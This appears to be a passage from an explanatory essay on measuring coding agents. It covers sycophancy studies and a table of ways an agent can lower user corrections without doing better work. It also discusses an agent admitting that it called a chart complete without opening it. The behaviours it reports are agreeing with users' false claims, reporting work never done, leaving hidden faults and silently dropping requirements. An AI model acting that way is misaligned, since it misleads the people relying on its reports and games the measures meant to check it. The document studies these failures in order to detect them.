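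Flattery is harder to find in a log because the agent may do exactly what it says. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training on people's preferences can increase it. If agreeable but wrong replies are overrepresented among the highest-rewarded replies, training makes them more common. A related method, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), has the simulated user rate each turn and trains the assistant to maximize the average rating. The assistant also did better on an independent checklist, so rewarding satisfaction doesn't necessarily make the work worse, but developers need a measure like that checklist to tell whether it does.

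Coding agents differ greatly in how readily they agree with the user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tests how agents respond when the user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. Over six replies, Codex went along with the user every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. In the same set of tests, most agents never took a shortcut and then reported the job as finished, so an agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

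Tests with only one reply miss much of an agent's sycophancy. In *FIGS* (2026), which covers longer conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steps in which an agent reconsiders its work can increase agreement with the user. Telling models to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in *FIGS*, but it also made seven of the eight models cold or paternalistic more often, so a useful test has to measure coldness and paternalism as well as sycophancy.

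| How corrections can fall without better work | Measure that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent reports work it didn't do | Comparing its report with the log |
| It leaves faults that are hard to see | Planted faults and tests that the agent can't read |
| It agrees with the user's mistake | A simulated user who insists on a false claim |
| It does only the easy part of the job | Scoring every requirement, including those it dropped |
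| The user gives up | Counting abandoned sessions and work that someone later redoes |

SWE-Together avoids part of the problem by reporting corrections and correctness separately. A silent but bad agent would have few corrections and a low success rate, and readers could see both.

### When the user needs to hear about the agent's conduct

An agent trained to return to the task quickly might cut off a discussion the user needs. In the better reply about Eastgate, the agent says, "I called the last chart complete without opening it." This doesn't help repair the chart, but the researcher learns that she can't rely on the agent's earlier assurance and that she needs to replace the old chart if she has already used it somewhere.

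The agent should keep discussing its own conduct when that conduct affects something beyond the current repair. If the script had deleted rows from the original rent files instead of a copy, correcting the chart wouldn't be enough. The agent would also have to say which files it changed, whether it can restore them and what it doesn't know. It should do this without waiting for a complaint, because the researcher may have no reason to open those files for months. It should also correct any false statements in its saved notes, since another agent may rely on them.

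Admitting a false report early may also save time. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 further user turns on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figures cover only reports that users challenged, so they don't show how much time an early admission would save. But the user would at least not have to discover the problem.

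The agent should answer a direct question directly, even if it considers the matter closed. If the researcher asks whether it opened the earlier charts, it should check the log and tell her instead of restating the goal. "No, only the latest one" would be enough. If she then says she sent the first chart to the partner office, the agent should first tell her that Eastgate is missing from that version.
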